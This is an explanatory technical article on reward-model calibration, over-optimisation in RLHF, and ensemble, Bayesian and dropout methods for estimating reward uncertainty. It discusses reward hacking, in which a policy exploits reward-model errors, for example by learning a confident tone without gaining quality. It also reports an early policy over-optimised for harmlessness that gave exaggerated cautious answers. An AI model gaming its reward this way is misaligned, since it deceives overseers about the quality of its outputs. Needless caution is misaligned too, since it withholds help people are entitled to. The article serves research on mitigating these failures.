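Reward models usually become less accurate on responses unlike their training data, and their confidence often doesn't fall enough to reflect this. The errors do the most damage when developers train a policy against the reward model, because training steers the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

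In 2023, LeVine and colleagues tested one reward model, from the OpenAssistant project, on text altered in ways that did not depend on the model's scores. The test pairs were summaries like those the model had trained on, with human choices between them. The researchers machine-translated the prompts (the texts to summarise), the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. The table gives averages over the three languages.

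| Translated text | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

If all the miscalibration is overconfidence, the last column is the model's average confidence. In that case, translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about one point. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by two points and confidence by nearly six, which made the model slightly less overconfident. The lower ECE in that row therefore doesn't mean that the model handled French prompts better than English ones.

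Some of the accuracy may have been lost because the labels no longer fit the translated summaries. The labels came from people who had read the English versions, and a translation program can add a clumsy phrase or remove one that had led them to reject a summary. The model was also badly calibrated even on familiar text. Its ECE there was 14.5%, several times the 3 to 4% that Zeng and colleagues measured for reward models trained and tested on a single dataset, so a better-calibrated model might respond differently to translation.

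To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also deleted, replaced and inserted words in the summaries at random, raising the probability of these changes in steps. At low probabilities, accuracy fell faster than confidence and ECE rose. At higher probabilities, confidence dropped quickly and caught up with accuracy, and ECE ended lower than on clean text. The translated summaries gave results similar to those at a probability of about 15%. The researchers suggest that translation is a mild shift because the underlying language model had seen many languages before its reward training.

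Scrambling the prompts had much less effect. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected. The model probably scored the summaries largely on features visible without the source text, such as fluency. A summary that reads well but misreports its source could then get a high score.

### Why a low error on nonsense is no comfort

The labels become less meaningful as scrambling increases, because people chose between two readable summaries, not two strings of random words. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may no longer hold for the most heavily scrambled text. If the labels are effectively coin tosses, any model that gives every pair about 50% has an ECE near zero, but a policy could learn nothing from its scores.

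Random changes also differ from those that training produces. Most random edits make a summary worse and bring the two scores closer together, whereas training reinforces changes that raise the policy's score. For example, suppose a reward model gives a probability of 50% on 9,900 pairs of nonsense responses and 99% on another 100, and is right half the time in each group. The ECE is only 0.01 × 0.49, or about half a percentage point, because the confident errors are rare. But if a policy learns to produce the overrated responses in those 100 pairs, these errors will become common.

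The same difference undermines a simple way to detect unfamiliar text. LeVine and colleagues computed an "energy score" for each pair, adapted from image classification:

energy = −log [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The energy is high when both responses have low scores, and the method treats this as a sign of unfamiliar text. It assigned higher energy to a pair with translated summaries than to an ordinary pair 73% of the time. The figure was 63% for translated prompts and 77% when both prompts and summaries were translated, compared with 50% for guessing. However, low scores can also mean that both responses are familiar but bad. The level of the scores for a prompt is also arbitrary. Finally, an optimised policy produces responses with high scores, which this method would treat as familiar.

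### Convincing text from unfamiliar sources

A reward model can also score unfamiliar text higher than it deserves. In 2022, Bai and colleagues evaluated their 52-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of responses chosen to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It picked the better response in 86% of pairs, but in three it was wrong with high confidence. In each of these, the assistant admitted ignorance in the better response and gave a polished answer with misleading details in the worse one. One prompt asked how the US presidential election works. In the better response, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a web search. In the worse one, it claimed to quote a government website and got the number of electors wrong.

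Researchers had written the misleading election answer by hand, but the reward model was trained only on text from language models. Bai and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain the error. Their crowdworkers also rarely checked facts, so the model may have learned to reward convincing detail, which could cause similar errors even on text like its training data.

A reward model's accuracy on familiar pairs may be a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with the implicit rewards of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response is based on how much more likely the trained policy is than the starting model to write it. On held-out pairs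 from the training source, the two were about equal, with the ordinary reward model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the ordinary model was more accurate in over 90%.

Two of the test sets used held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, but with responses from a Llama 3 model, either before or after preference training. The ordinary reward model was more accurate on these sets too. The experiments measured only accuracy, and GPT-4 labeled the Llama responses, so the experiments don't show whether either kind of reward was calibrated to human preferences.

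### Testing a policy with a second reward model

Bai and colleagues tested how far a policy can be trained against a reward model before the scores become unreliable. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored the same outputs with the other. For about the first 150,000 training samples, the two models gave similar average scores. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

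Each reward model has errors that depend on which comparisons happened to be in its half of the data. A policy that exploits one model's errors raises that model's score without raising the other's, which opens the gap. But as the researchers note, both reward models can overrate the same responses, because both halves came from the same crowdworkers and language models. Real quality may therefore have stopped improving well before the scores diverged. The outputs were also no more than 32 tokens (word fragments) long, so the figure of 150,000 samples may not apply to longer responses.

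Larger reward models remained more reliable as policies were trained against them. The team trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in two setups. In one, every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Policies trained against the small reward models eventually scored poorly when evaluated with the largest one.

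A policy can also be far from the training data on some prompts and close to it on others. During one earlier run, the policy's scores on harmlessness prompts reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range. Averaging the scores over all prompts would have hidden this difference. Policies from that stage of the project often gave exaggerated answers to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

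### Predicted and actual preferences for a trained policy

Bai and colleagues tested this more directly by asking people. They had crowdworkers chat with two versions of a policy at a time, saved at different points in training, and choose between their replies at each turn. They calculated an Elo rating for each version from these choices, then compared the ratings with the reward model's average scores, converted to the same scale. The policy improved, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

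Overconfidence about the policy's outputs is only one possible cause of the gap between the predictions and the live test. The predictions came from replies to existing conversations that other models had taken part in, whereas in the live test the two policies being compared had written all the earlier replies. Averaging the reward model's scores over the live conversations instead removed a significant part of the gap, so some of the error came from the change in prompts.

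Adding up margins over a long training run may also cause errors. If people prefer version B to version A 88% of the time, and version C to version B 88% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they prefer C to A 98% of the time, but the true rate may be lower.

The team also recalculated the ratings using only which reply the reward model scored higher, and found little change. This doesn't establish that wrong rankings, rather than inflated margins, caused the remaining gap, because counting only the winner can also inflate the ratings. If people prefer one version's reply 70% of the time in every pair, a perfectly calibrated reward model scores that version's reply higher 100% of the time. The experiment therefore clearly shows that the predictions were too high on optimised outputs, but not how much of the excess was overconfidence.

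### How quality rises and then falls

Human judgements are expensive, so most studies of over-optimisation let a large reward model stand in for people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the outputs with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

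best-of-n: d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The proxy's score keeps rising past both peaks. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, while a larger policy over-optimised about as much as a smaller one.

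These curves also show the limits of correcting a reward model only once, before optimisation. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's preference probabilities on a validation set, which amounts to temperature scaling. The proxies' scores still rose above the gold scores as optimisation continued.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the data. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

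√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The reason for the logarithm is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If quality is normally distributed, the best of N responses is better than average by an amount that grows only as the square root of log N. Ignoring constants, increasing the dataset from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the useful divergence by 2.3 and the achievable gain by about 11%. The theory assumes that the quality of one response carries no information about another, which real reward models don't need, but the formula still explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

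The pattern also appears outside reward models trained on comparisons, when rewards come from checking a response against a list of written criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical experiment with this kind of reward. The gold score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then declined while the score measured by the training reward rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

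### Why best-of-n can leave calibrated scores right on average

Best-of-n picks the responses with the highest scores, which are also the ones whose scores are most likely to be too high. If the scores are already adjusted for their own error, this selection doesn't guarantee that the winner's score is an overestimate.

Let q be the true quality of a response, on the same scale as the score s. Suppose that for each prompt, among the starting model's responses with any given score, the average quality equals that score:

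E[q | s] = s

Suppose we draw 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score, which is 2. The winner's expected quality is still 2, because the other 15 responses are independent draws and their lower scores add no information about the winner's quality beyond its own score. The same is true at every winning score, so the winners' average score equals their average quality.

To illustrate the condition, suppose the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward model's raw score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The raw score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the highest raw score among 16 responses averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

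Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the score, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. Gao and colleagues give the general formula, in which the expected quality is the raw score times

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here that fraction is one half, so the winner's true quality averages 1.25, and the raw score overestimates it by a factor of two. If the developer halves every score, the same response still wins, but its score now averages 1.25, which matches its average true quality.

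| n | KL divergence | Winner's raw score | Winner's halved score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Halving the scores corrects the predicted quality but doesn't change which response is chosen. With error-free scores, best-of-16 would select a response of quality 1.77 instead of 1.25, and no rescaling can recover that difference. True quality also keeps rising with n in this example. As Gao and colleagues point out, independent error of this kind can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

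A similar argument applies to preference probabilities. If the predicted probability is right for every pair of scores on a prompt, it is also right when one response is a best-of-n winner and the other is a fresh sample. This condition differs slightly from the one on average quality. When two responses' halved scores differ by 1, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scored one is 73%, but they would prefer it about 70% of the time because the true qualities vary around the scores. A developer who fits the temperature to human choices will therefore shrink the scores to slightly less than half.

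### When the guarantee fails for best-of-n

The condition has to hold within each prompt, and a reward model can be calibrated across many prompts without meeting it. For instance, suppose all responses to the same prompt are equally good, but quality varies between prompts with a variance of 1. The raw score again adds an independent error with a variance of 1 for each response, and the developer halves the score. Across the whole dataset, responses with the same halved score have an average quality equal to that score. But within a prompt, scores differ only because of error, so the winner of best-of-16 has an average score of 0.88 and an average quality of 0, the same as a random response.

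The condition must also hold at scores that are rare in the starting model's outputs. In the table's example, if one response in 1,000 has an odd feature that gives it a raw score of 8 but a true quality of −3, that response is nearly always selected when it is among the candidates. With 16 samples, at least one such response appears 1.6% of the time, and the average quality of the selected response drops only from 1.25 to 1.18. With 100 samples, one appears 10% of the time, and average quality is 1.32. With 1,000 samples, one appears 63% of the time, and average quality falls to −1.05.

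Quality therefore rises and then falls, as in the gold-score curves for best-of-n. A developer who labels 1,000 ordinary responses will see about one with the odd feature, too few to notice the problem. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't fix it even with more data, because neither can rank a response with a score of 8 below one with a score of 3.

### What reinforcement learning changes

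In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could also preserve the guarantee. For a given prompt, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its score. The mix of responses at each score therefore stays the same, and so does their average quality.

Training changes parameters that affect many responses together, rather than reweighting each response separately, so it can make some responses much more common than others with the same score. Suppose the error in the worked example is a bonus for a confident tone. In the starting model's outputs, a raw score of 2.5 is on average half quality and half tone. A policy that learns only to sound confident can reach an average raw score of 2.5 with no gain in quality. Halving that score gives an estimated quality of 1.25, but the true average is still 0. Tone is probably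 also easier to learn than quality, since the same change works on every prompt.

A KL penalty limits this kind of change but doesn't rule it out. The policy needs a divergence of about 1.6 to reach a raw score of 2.5 by the theoretical route, which raises quality and tone equally, and about 3.1 to reach it by tone alone. Both are small compared with the range in Bai and colleagues' runs, where the divergence typically stayed below 100.

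Reinforcement learning can also reach scores that the starting model almost never produces. To match a divergence of 20 with best-of-n, a developer would need over a billion samples per prompt. The comparison is rough because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so some of that divergence doesn't raise the score. Still, human choices between the starting model's outputs can't verify the reward model's scores in a range those outputs almost never reach.

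Developers can check whether training has changed the meaning of a score. For each prompt, they can pair a response from the trained policy with an equally scored response from the starting model and ask people which they prefer. Equal scores imply a preference probability of 50%. If people choose the trained policy's response only 40% of the time, the same score now corresponds to lower quality than it did for the starting model.

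Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a larger dataset may not keep a reward model accurate as responses move away from the training data. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly has to trade errors on some responses against errors on others. Training on the starting model's outputs keeps errors small on the responses that model writes often, even if errors elsewhere are large. Even with unlimited data of the same kind, the reward model converges to this compromise. In a toy task with two-dimensional actions instead of text, a small reward model was accurate on the starting policy's actions, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from them, and the true reward rose at first and then declined.

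### A measurement of calibration during training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured a reward's calibration on a policy's outputs throughout reinforcement learning. The reward was a 27-billion-parameter judge's estimate of the probability that an answer to a maths problem was correct. Before training the policy, the researchers used 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models to correct the judge's probabilities with Platt scaling, and they kept this correction fixed. They then used the judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and compared the judge's probabilities with the answer key on all 25,600 answers the policy produced.

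The judge's ECE was 0.074. A judge built on the same language model, but with probabilities read from its answer tokens, had an ECE of 0.141 in its own training run. The better-calibrated judge was slightly underconfident, with an average probability that stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the share of correct answers through all 100 training steps, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit it.

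The result was worse when the researchers trained a policy only on problems that it had mostly failed before. The judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 28%, but only 17% were correct. The change in problems, rather than the training, seems to have caused this overconfidence, because the judge accepted 9 to 10% of wrong answers throughout. The correction had come from problems of mixed difficulty. The judge was also overconfident on problems from other fields. In a fixed set of programming answers, those that it gave an uncorrected probability above 90% were correct only 74% of the time, compared with 87% for maths.

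This is good evidence that a reward can stay roughly calibrated over a short training run, but it has several limits. The judge was far larger than the policy, and a longer run could expose errors that 100 steps did not. The company that built the judge ran the study. The labels record whether answers were correct, not whether people preferred them. The ECE pools all the problems, so a judge can do well partly by telling easy problems from hard ones. Judging answers within a single problem was harder, and when exactly one of eight answers was correct, the judge ranked it first 59% of the time.

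### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

The obvious remedy is to collect human preferences on the current policy's responses. Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly for about five weeks. They had crowdworkers compare responses from their latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and used the combined data to train a new reward model and new policies. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, they used several versions of the policy at once.

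Their final reward model picked the human favourite in 74% of pairs from the original model, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% of pairs from the trained policies. The researchers think accuracy fell because better responses are harder to tell apart. As with the high-scoring pairs, lower accuracy alone doesn't show overconfidence. The team published no separate calibration curve for the new comparisons, so it is unknown whether retraining restored calibration on them.

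Retraining produced better policies in a controlled experiment. The team trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses, and another on an equally large dataset split evenly among the original model, best-of-n sampling and the trained policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model.

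Keeping the older comparisons in the training data may be important. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied simulated control tasks in which a reward model and an agent learn together. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In one task, which simulated a running animal, they varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons. When it trained for longer, the first agent performed better but the new agent performed worse. They suspect the comparisons had become concentrated on good behaviour, leaving the reward model with little information about the poor behaviour that a new agent starts with. They found no significant effect of this kind in their simpler tasks, and they did not test language models.

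Ackermann and colleagues propose a way to update the reward model without new human choices. Their method retrains it on the original comparisons, but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a pair is

w = [π(A) π(B)] / [π₀(A) π₀(B)]

where π is the current policy's probability for a response and π₀ the starting model's. On Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summary 73.6% of the time after two such updates, compared with 62.9% for standard training.

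The weighting probably explains only part of this gain. Extreme weights make training unstable, so the method compresses them by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a billion times less likely to write than the starting model still gets about 98% of the normal weight. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the starting model. In a single run of each version, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, the new penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

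Weighting also can't supply information that the original comparisons lack, because it only changes how much each comparison counts. If the starting model never produced the odd responses that a later policy produces, no pair in the data shows how people judge them.

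## How can a reward model's own ignorance be estimated?

A reward model scores every response, even one unlike anything in its training comparisons, and the score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Researchers estimate this epistemic uncertainty by asking how much a score could change while the model still fit its training data about equally well. Some train several reward models and compare their scores. Others calculate how tightly the training comparisons constrain the weights of a single model.

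### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, and each model in it is a member. For a pair of responses, member k gives a probability p_k that people prefer the first response, and p̄ is the average over all members. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%. The entropy of the average prediction splits exactly into two parts:

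H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − mean of H(p_k)] + mean of H(p_k)

The part in brackets is epistemic and the last term is aleatoric.

| Members' probabilities | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 30%, half 70% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The epistemic part is also the average number of bits that one person's choice would provide about which member is right. If half the members predict 10% and half predict 90%, a single choice is strong evidence for one half or the other. If they all predict 50%, it provides no evidence about which member is right.

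The variance calculation described earlier also separates the two kinds of uncertainty, but in different proportions. For the third row, the epistemic share is 64% by that calculation, compared with 53% here.

According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), whether disagreement within an ensemble counts as epistemic also depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. If the developer will deploy one member and doesn't know which is best, the disagreement is uncertainty about that choice. If the developer deploys the average, there is no choice to make, and the disagreement becomes part of the average's ordinary entropy.

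The calculation assumes that each member's probabilities are accurate. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair and every member gives 99%, the aleatoric part is 0.08 bits when it should be 0.88, and the epistemic part is zero even though all the members are wrong.

### Full ensembles

Ensemble members trained in exactly the same way would be identical, so developers have to introduce differences. Gleave and Irving copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy its own randomly initialised final layer, and trained the whole network on the comparisons. Each member also trained on its own random half of the data, with every comparison counted twice.

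Reward models trained from copies of the same pretrained model may be too similar for their disagreement to capture all of their uncertainty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each pretrained model. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs like the training data. But when picking the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different winners more than half the time. Reward models from the same run agreed more often. An ensemble that varies only the later training therefore misses some of the uncertainty.

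Five full models need five times the memory and computation of one, and few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model five times. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models for best-of-n but couldn't load all three during reinforcement learning.

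Small ensembles also give a noisy estimate of their own spread. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of the estimated variance as √(2/(K − 1)) for K members. That is 71% with five members and 32% with 20, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. Adding members makes the estimate more precise, but the spread still leaves out errors that all the members share.

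### Heads and adapters

Most of a reward model's parameters are in the network that processes the text, so developers can save memory by sharing that network among the members of an ensemble. In this design, called a head ensemble, each member has its own small final part, or head. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses small neural networks as heads on a frozen language model to decide which responses to have compared.

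A compromise is to let each ensemble member adjust the shared network slightly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, two thin matrices of width 16 contain about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

The table compares the sizes of five-member ensembles built on a model with 7 billion parameters. M is the number of parameters in the network, L the number in a linear head, and A the number in an adapter.

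| Ensemble of k members | Parameters | With five members |
|---|---|---|
| Full models | k(M + L) | 35 billion |
| Linear heads | M + kL | 7 billion + about 20,000 |
| LoRA adapters | M + kL + kA | 7 billion + about 90 million |

Adapters save memory, but they save less computation than a head ensemble, in which the network processes each response only once. Each adapter changes the network's intermediate results, so the network has to process every response once per ensemble member.

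Sharing the network removes part of the uncertainty that the ensemble is supposed to measure. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), which studies image models, makes this precise. Let θ be the shared weights, φ the weights that differ between members, and I the mutual information, which is the epistemic part of the entropy. Then

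I(Y; θ, φ | x) = I(Y; θ | x) + I(Y; φ | x, θ)

where x is the input and Y the outcome. An ensemble with one fixed θ measures only the last term, and only for that θ. If an input is so unfamiliar that the shared network represents it badly, the disagreement that would reveal this is in the missing term. A head ensemble that reads a sarcastic answer as sincere, for example, can agree perfectly on the wrong score.

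*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) measures this effect in robotics by comparing an ensemble with a shared network to independently trained models, all predicting a robot's movements. The independent models were about half as overconfident 100 steps ahead. Even so, the true value fell within one standard deviation of their prediction 15% of the time, when it should have been 68%.

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't help much if they are all alike. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), five heads with different settings gave better estimates of epistemic uncertainty than 15 with the same settings. Adding heads did not improve the estimates of human disagreement, which had to be learned from data on how people disagreed.

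LoRA ensembles have the same weakness. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, 2024) found that adapters with different random starts were too similar to give good uncertainty estimates, so they added a term to the training loss that pushes the adapters' matrices in different directions. This makes the adapters differ, but not necessarily in ways that reflect what the preference data leave unresolved.

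### A Bayesian linear head

This method needs only one trained reward model. The network turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers z, called features, and a linear head computes the score as their weighted sum, θᵀz. The developer freezes the network and estimates how precisely the preference comparisons determine the weights θ.

Before seeing any data, the method assumes that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. After training, it uses the Laplace approximation, which describes the remaining uncertainty as a normal distribution around the fitted weights. This distribution is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly raise the loss. The curvature of the loss is

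C = λI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where I is now the identity matrix, the sum runs over the training pairs, d is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and p is the probability the model gives to the chosen response. The standard deviation of a score is then

u = √(zᵀ C⁻¹ z)

Suppose there are only two features, accuracy and humour. In each of 500 training pairs, the responses differ by 1 in accuracy and not at all in humour, so d is (1, 0) or (−1, 0). If the fitted weight on accuracy is 1, then p(1 − p) is about 0.2 for each pair, and together the pairs add about 98 to the top-left entry of C. With λ = 1, C has diagonal entries of about 99 and 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse has diagonal entries of about 0.01 and 1.

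| Features (accuracy, humour) | Uncertainty of the score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| (0, 3) | 3.00 |

The model has learned how much people value accuracy, but its training data don't show how much they value humour, so its uncertainty grows in proportion to how funny a response is. Another 500 pairs of the same kind would lower the first figure to 0.07 and leave the others almost unchanged.

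The uncertainty about humour comes entirely from the initial assumption. If λ were 0.01, the figure for (0, 1) would be 10 instead of 1. The method can identify a direction the data don't cover, but the developer's choice of λ determines the size of the uncertainty there.

The calculation adds little computation. Once the developer has inverted C, each response takes one pass through the network and about one multiplication per matrix entry, or 17 million for 4,096 features. The developer can also add the calculation to an existing reward model, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does with a head of about 512 parameters.

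Like a head ensemble, the method treats the features as correct. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights throughout the network, which covers some uncertainty about the features. The gradient of the score with respect to those weights replaces z in the formula for u, so this approach requires a gradient for every response.

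The estimate also depends on which features go into the matrix. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar formula, derived for infinitely wide networks, but builds the matrix from the features of individual responses instead of the differences within pairs. Suppose the 500 pairs above each compare a response at (1, 1) with one at (0, 1). Every response is then equally funny, so the comparisons still contain no evidence about humour. But the matrix of individual responses counts humour 1,000 times, once for each response. The formula then gives an uncertainty of 0.063 for accuracy and 0.045 for humour, up to a common factor, so humour would look better known than accuracy even though people never got to judge it.

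### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on when the trained model makes predictions. The developer scores the same response several times, with different parts off each time, and uses the spread of the scores to estimate the model's uncertainty. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) uses dropout with language models because memory limits rule out many other methods.

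The spread doesn't necessarily reflect a lack of data. Suppose dropout removes each feature of a linear head with probability q and scales up the remaining ones to compensate. The variance of the score is then

q/(1 − q) × Σ θᵢ² zᵢ²

The standard deviation that dropout produces depends on the weights and features, but not on the number of comparisons used to fit the weights. In the example of accuracy and humour, the fitted weights are 1 and 0, because nothing in the data moves the weight on humour away from zero. With a dropout rate of q = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.33 for a response at (1, 0) and zero for one at (0, 1), so dropout gives no uncertainty in the direction that the training data missed.

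Dropout in a deeper network is more complicated but can fail in a similar way. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted small networks to points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle of the data. Two standard Bayesian methods gave much higher uncertainty in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout gave roughly the same uncertainty everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts gave a more sensible pattern, but this is an ensemble, so it takes the extra compute of training and running several networks. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) argues on theoretical grounds that the distribution dropout produces is essentially non-Bayesian. The curve-fitting experiments were simple regression problems, so they justify testing dropout on reward models before relying on it, but don't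 prove that it always fails there.

### Why the spread of raw scores can mislead

Preference probabilities depend only on the margin between two responses' scores, so each member of an ensemble can add a different constant to all its scores on a prompt without changing its predictions. For example, one member scores two responses 4 and 3, and another scores them 14 and 13. Both margins are 1, but the standard deviation of the first response's score is 7.1. Taking the lowest score across members, a common way to be cautious, would select the member with the lowest constant.

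Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty to the training loss for each pair:

η [r(chosen) + r(rejected)]²

With a margin of 1, the penalty is zero when the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. If both members in the example learn these scores, the false disagreement disappears. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and describes it as crucial but often overlooked. However, the best settings it found for the head ensemble had the penalty turned off for three of the ten starting models. In those cases, a separate penalty that keeps each head close to its initial weights may have limited the constants.

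Developers can avoid the problem by measuring the spread of the margins or the preference probabilities, because the constants cancel in both. Gleave and Irving used the probabilities.

### The uncertainty of a margin

A similar cancellation means that the uncertainties of two scores don't determine the uncertainty of the margin between them. The variance of the margin is

Var(r_A − r_B) = Var(r_A) + Var(r_B) − 2 Cov(r_A, r_B)

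In the example of accuracy and humour, a response at (1, 1) and another at (0, 1) each have a score uncertainty of about 1.00, nearly all of it from the unknown value of humour. The responses are equally funny, so this unknown cancels and the margin's uncertainty is only 0.10. Adding the two uncertainties would give 2.00. The sum is right only when the errors are perfectly opposed, as with responses at (0, 1) and (0, −1).

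For a Bayesian head, the solution is to replace z in the formula for u with the difference between the two responses' features. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) does this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning in which the policy learns from how each response's score compares with the average for the same prompt. It subtracts the average features of the prompt's responses from each response's features before computing u.

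### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* tests four of these methods under common conditions.

| Method | Source of the spread | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small two-layer networks on frozen features | 32 billion |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters, each with its own linear head | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random patterns, applied to the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model | 4 billion |
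| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation on frozen features | 32 billion |

The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers chose the settings using UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons with AI-generated labels. They also trained on Skywork's 77,000 comparisons and on 273,000 from the Tulu 3 project, and tested every model on RewardBench.

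Each method produces a score r and an uncertainty u for each response, which give an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. For example, if β = 2 and the responses score 2 and 1, the prediction is confident if both uncertainties are 0.2, but not if both are 0.3. A confident error is a confident prediction that favours the wrong response.

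To rank the methods, the paper rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors:

CT / [a + 0.2(1 − a)] − CF / [(1 − a) + 0.2a]

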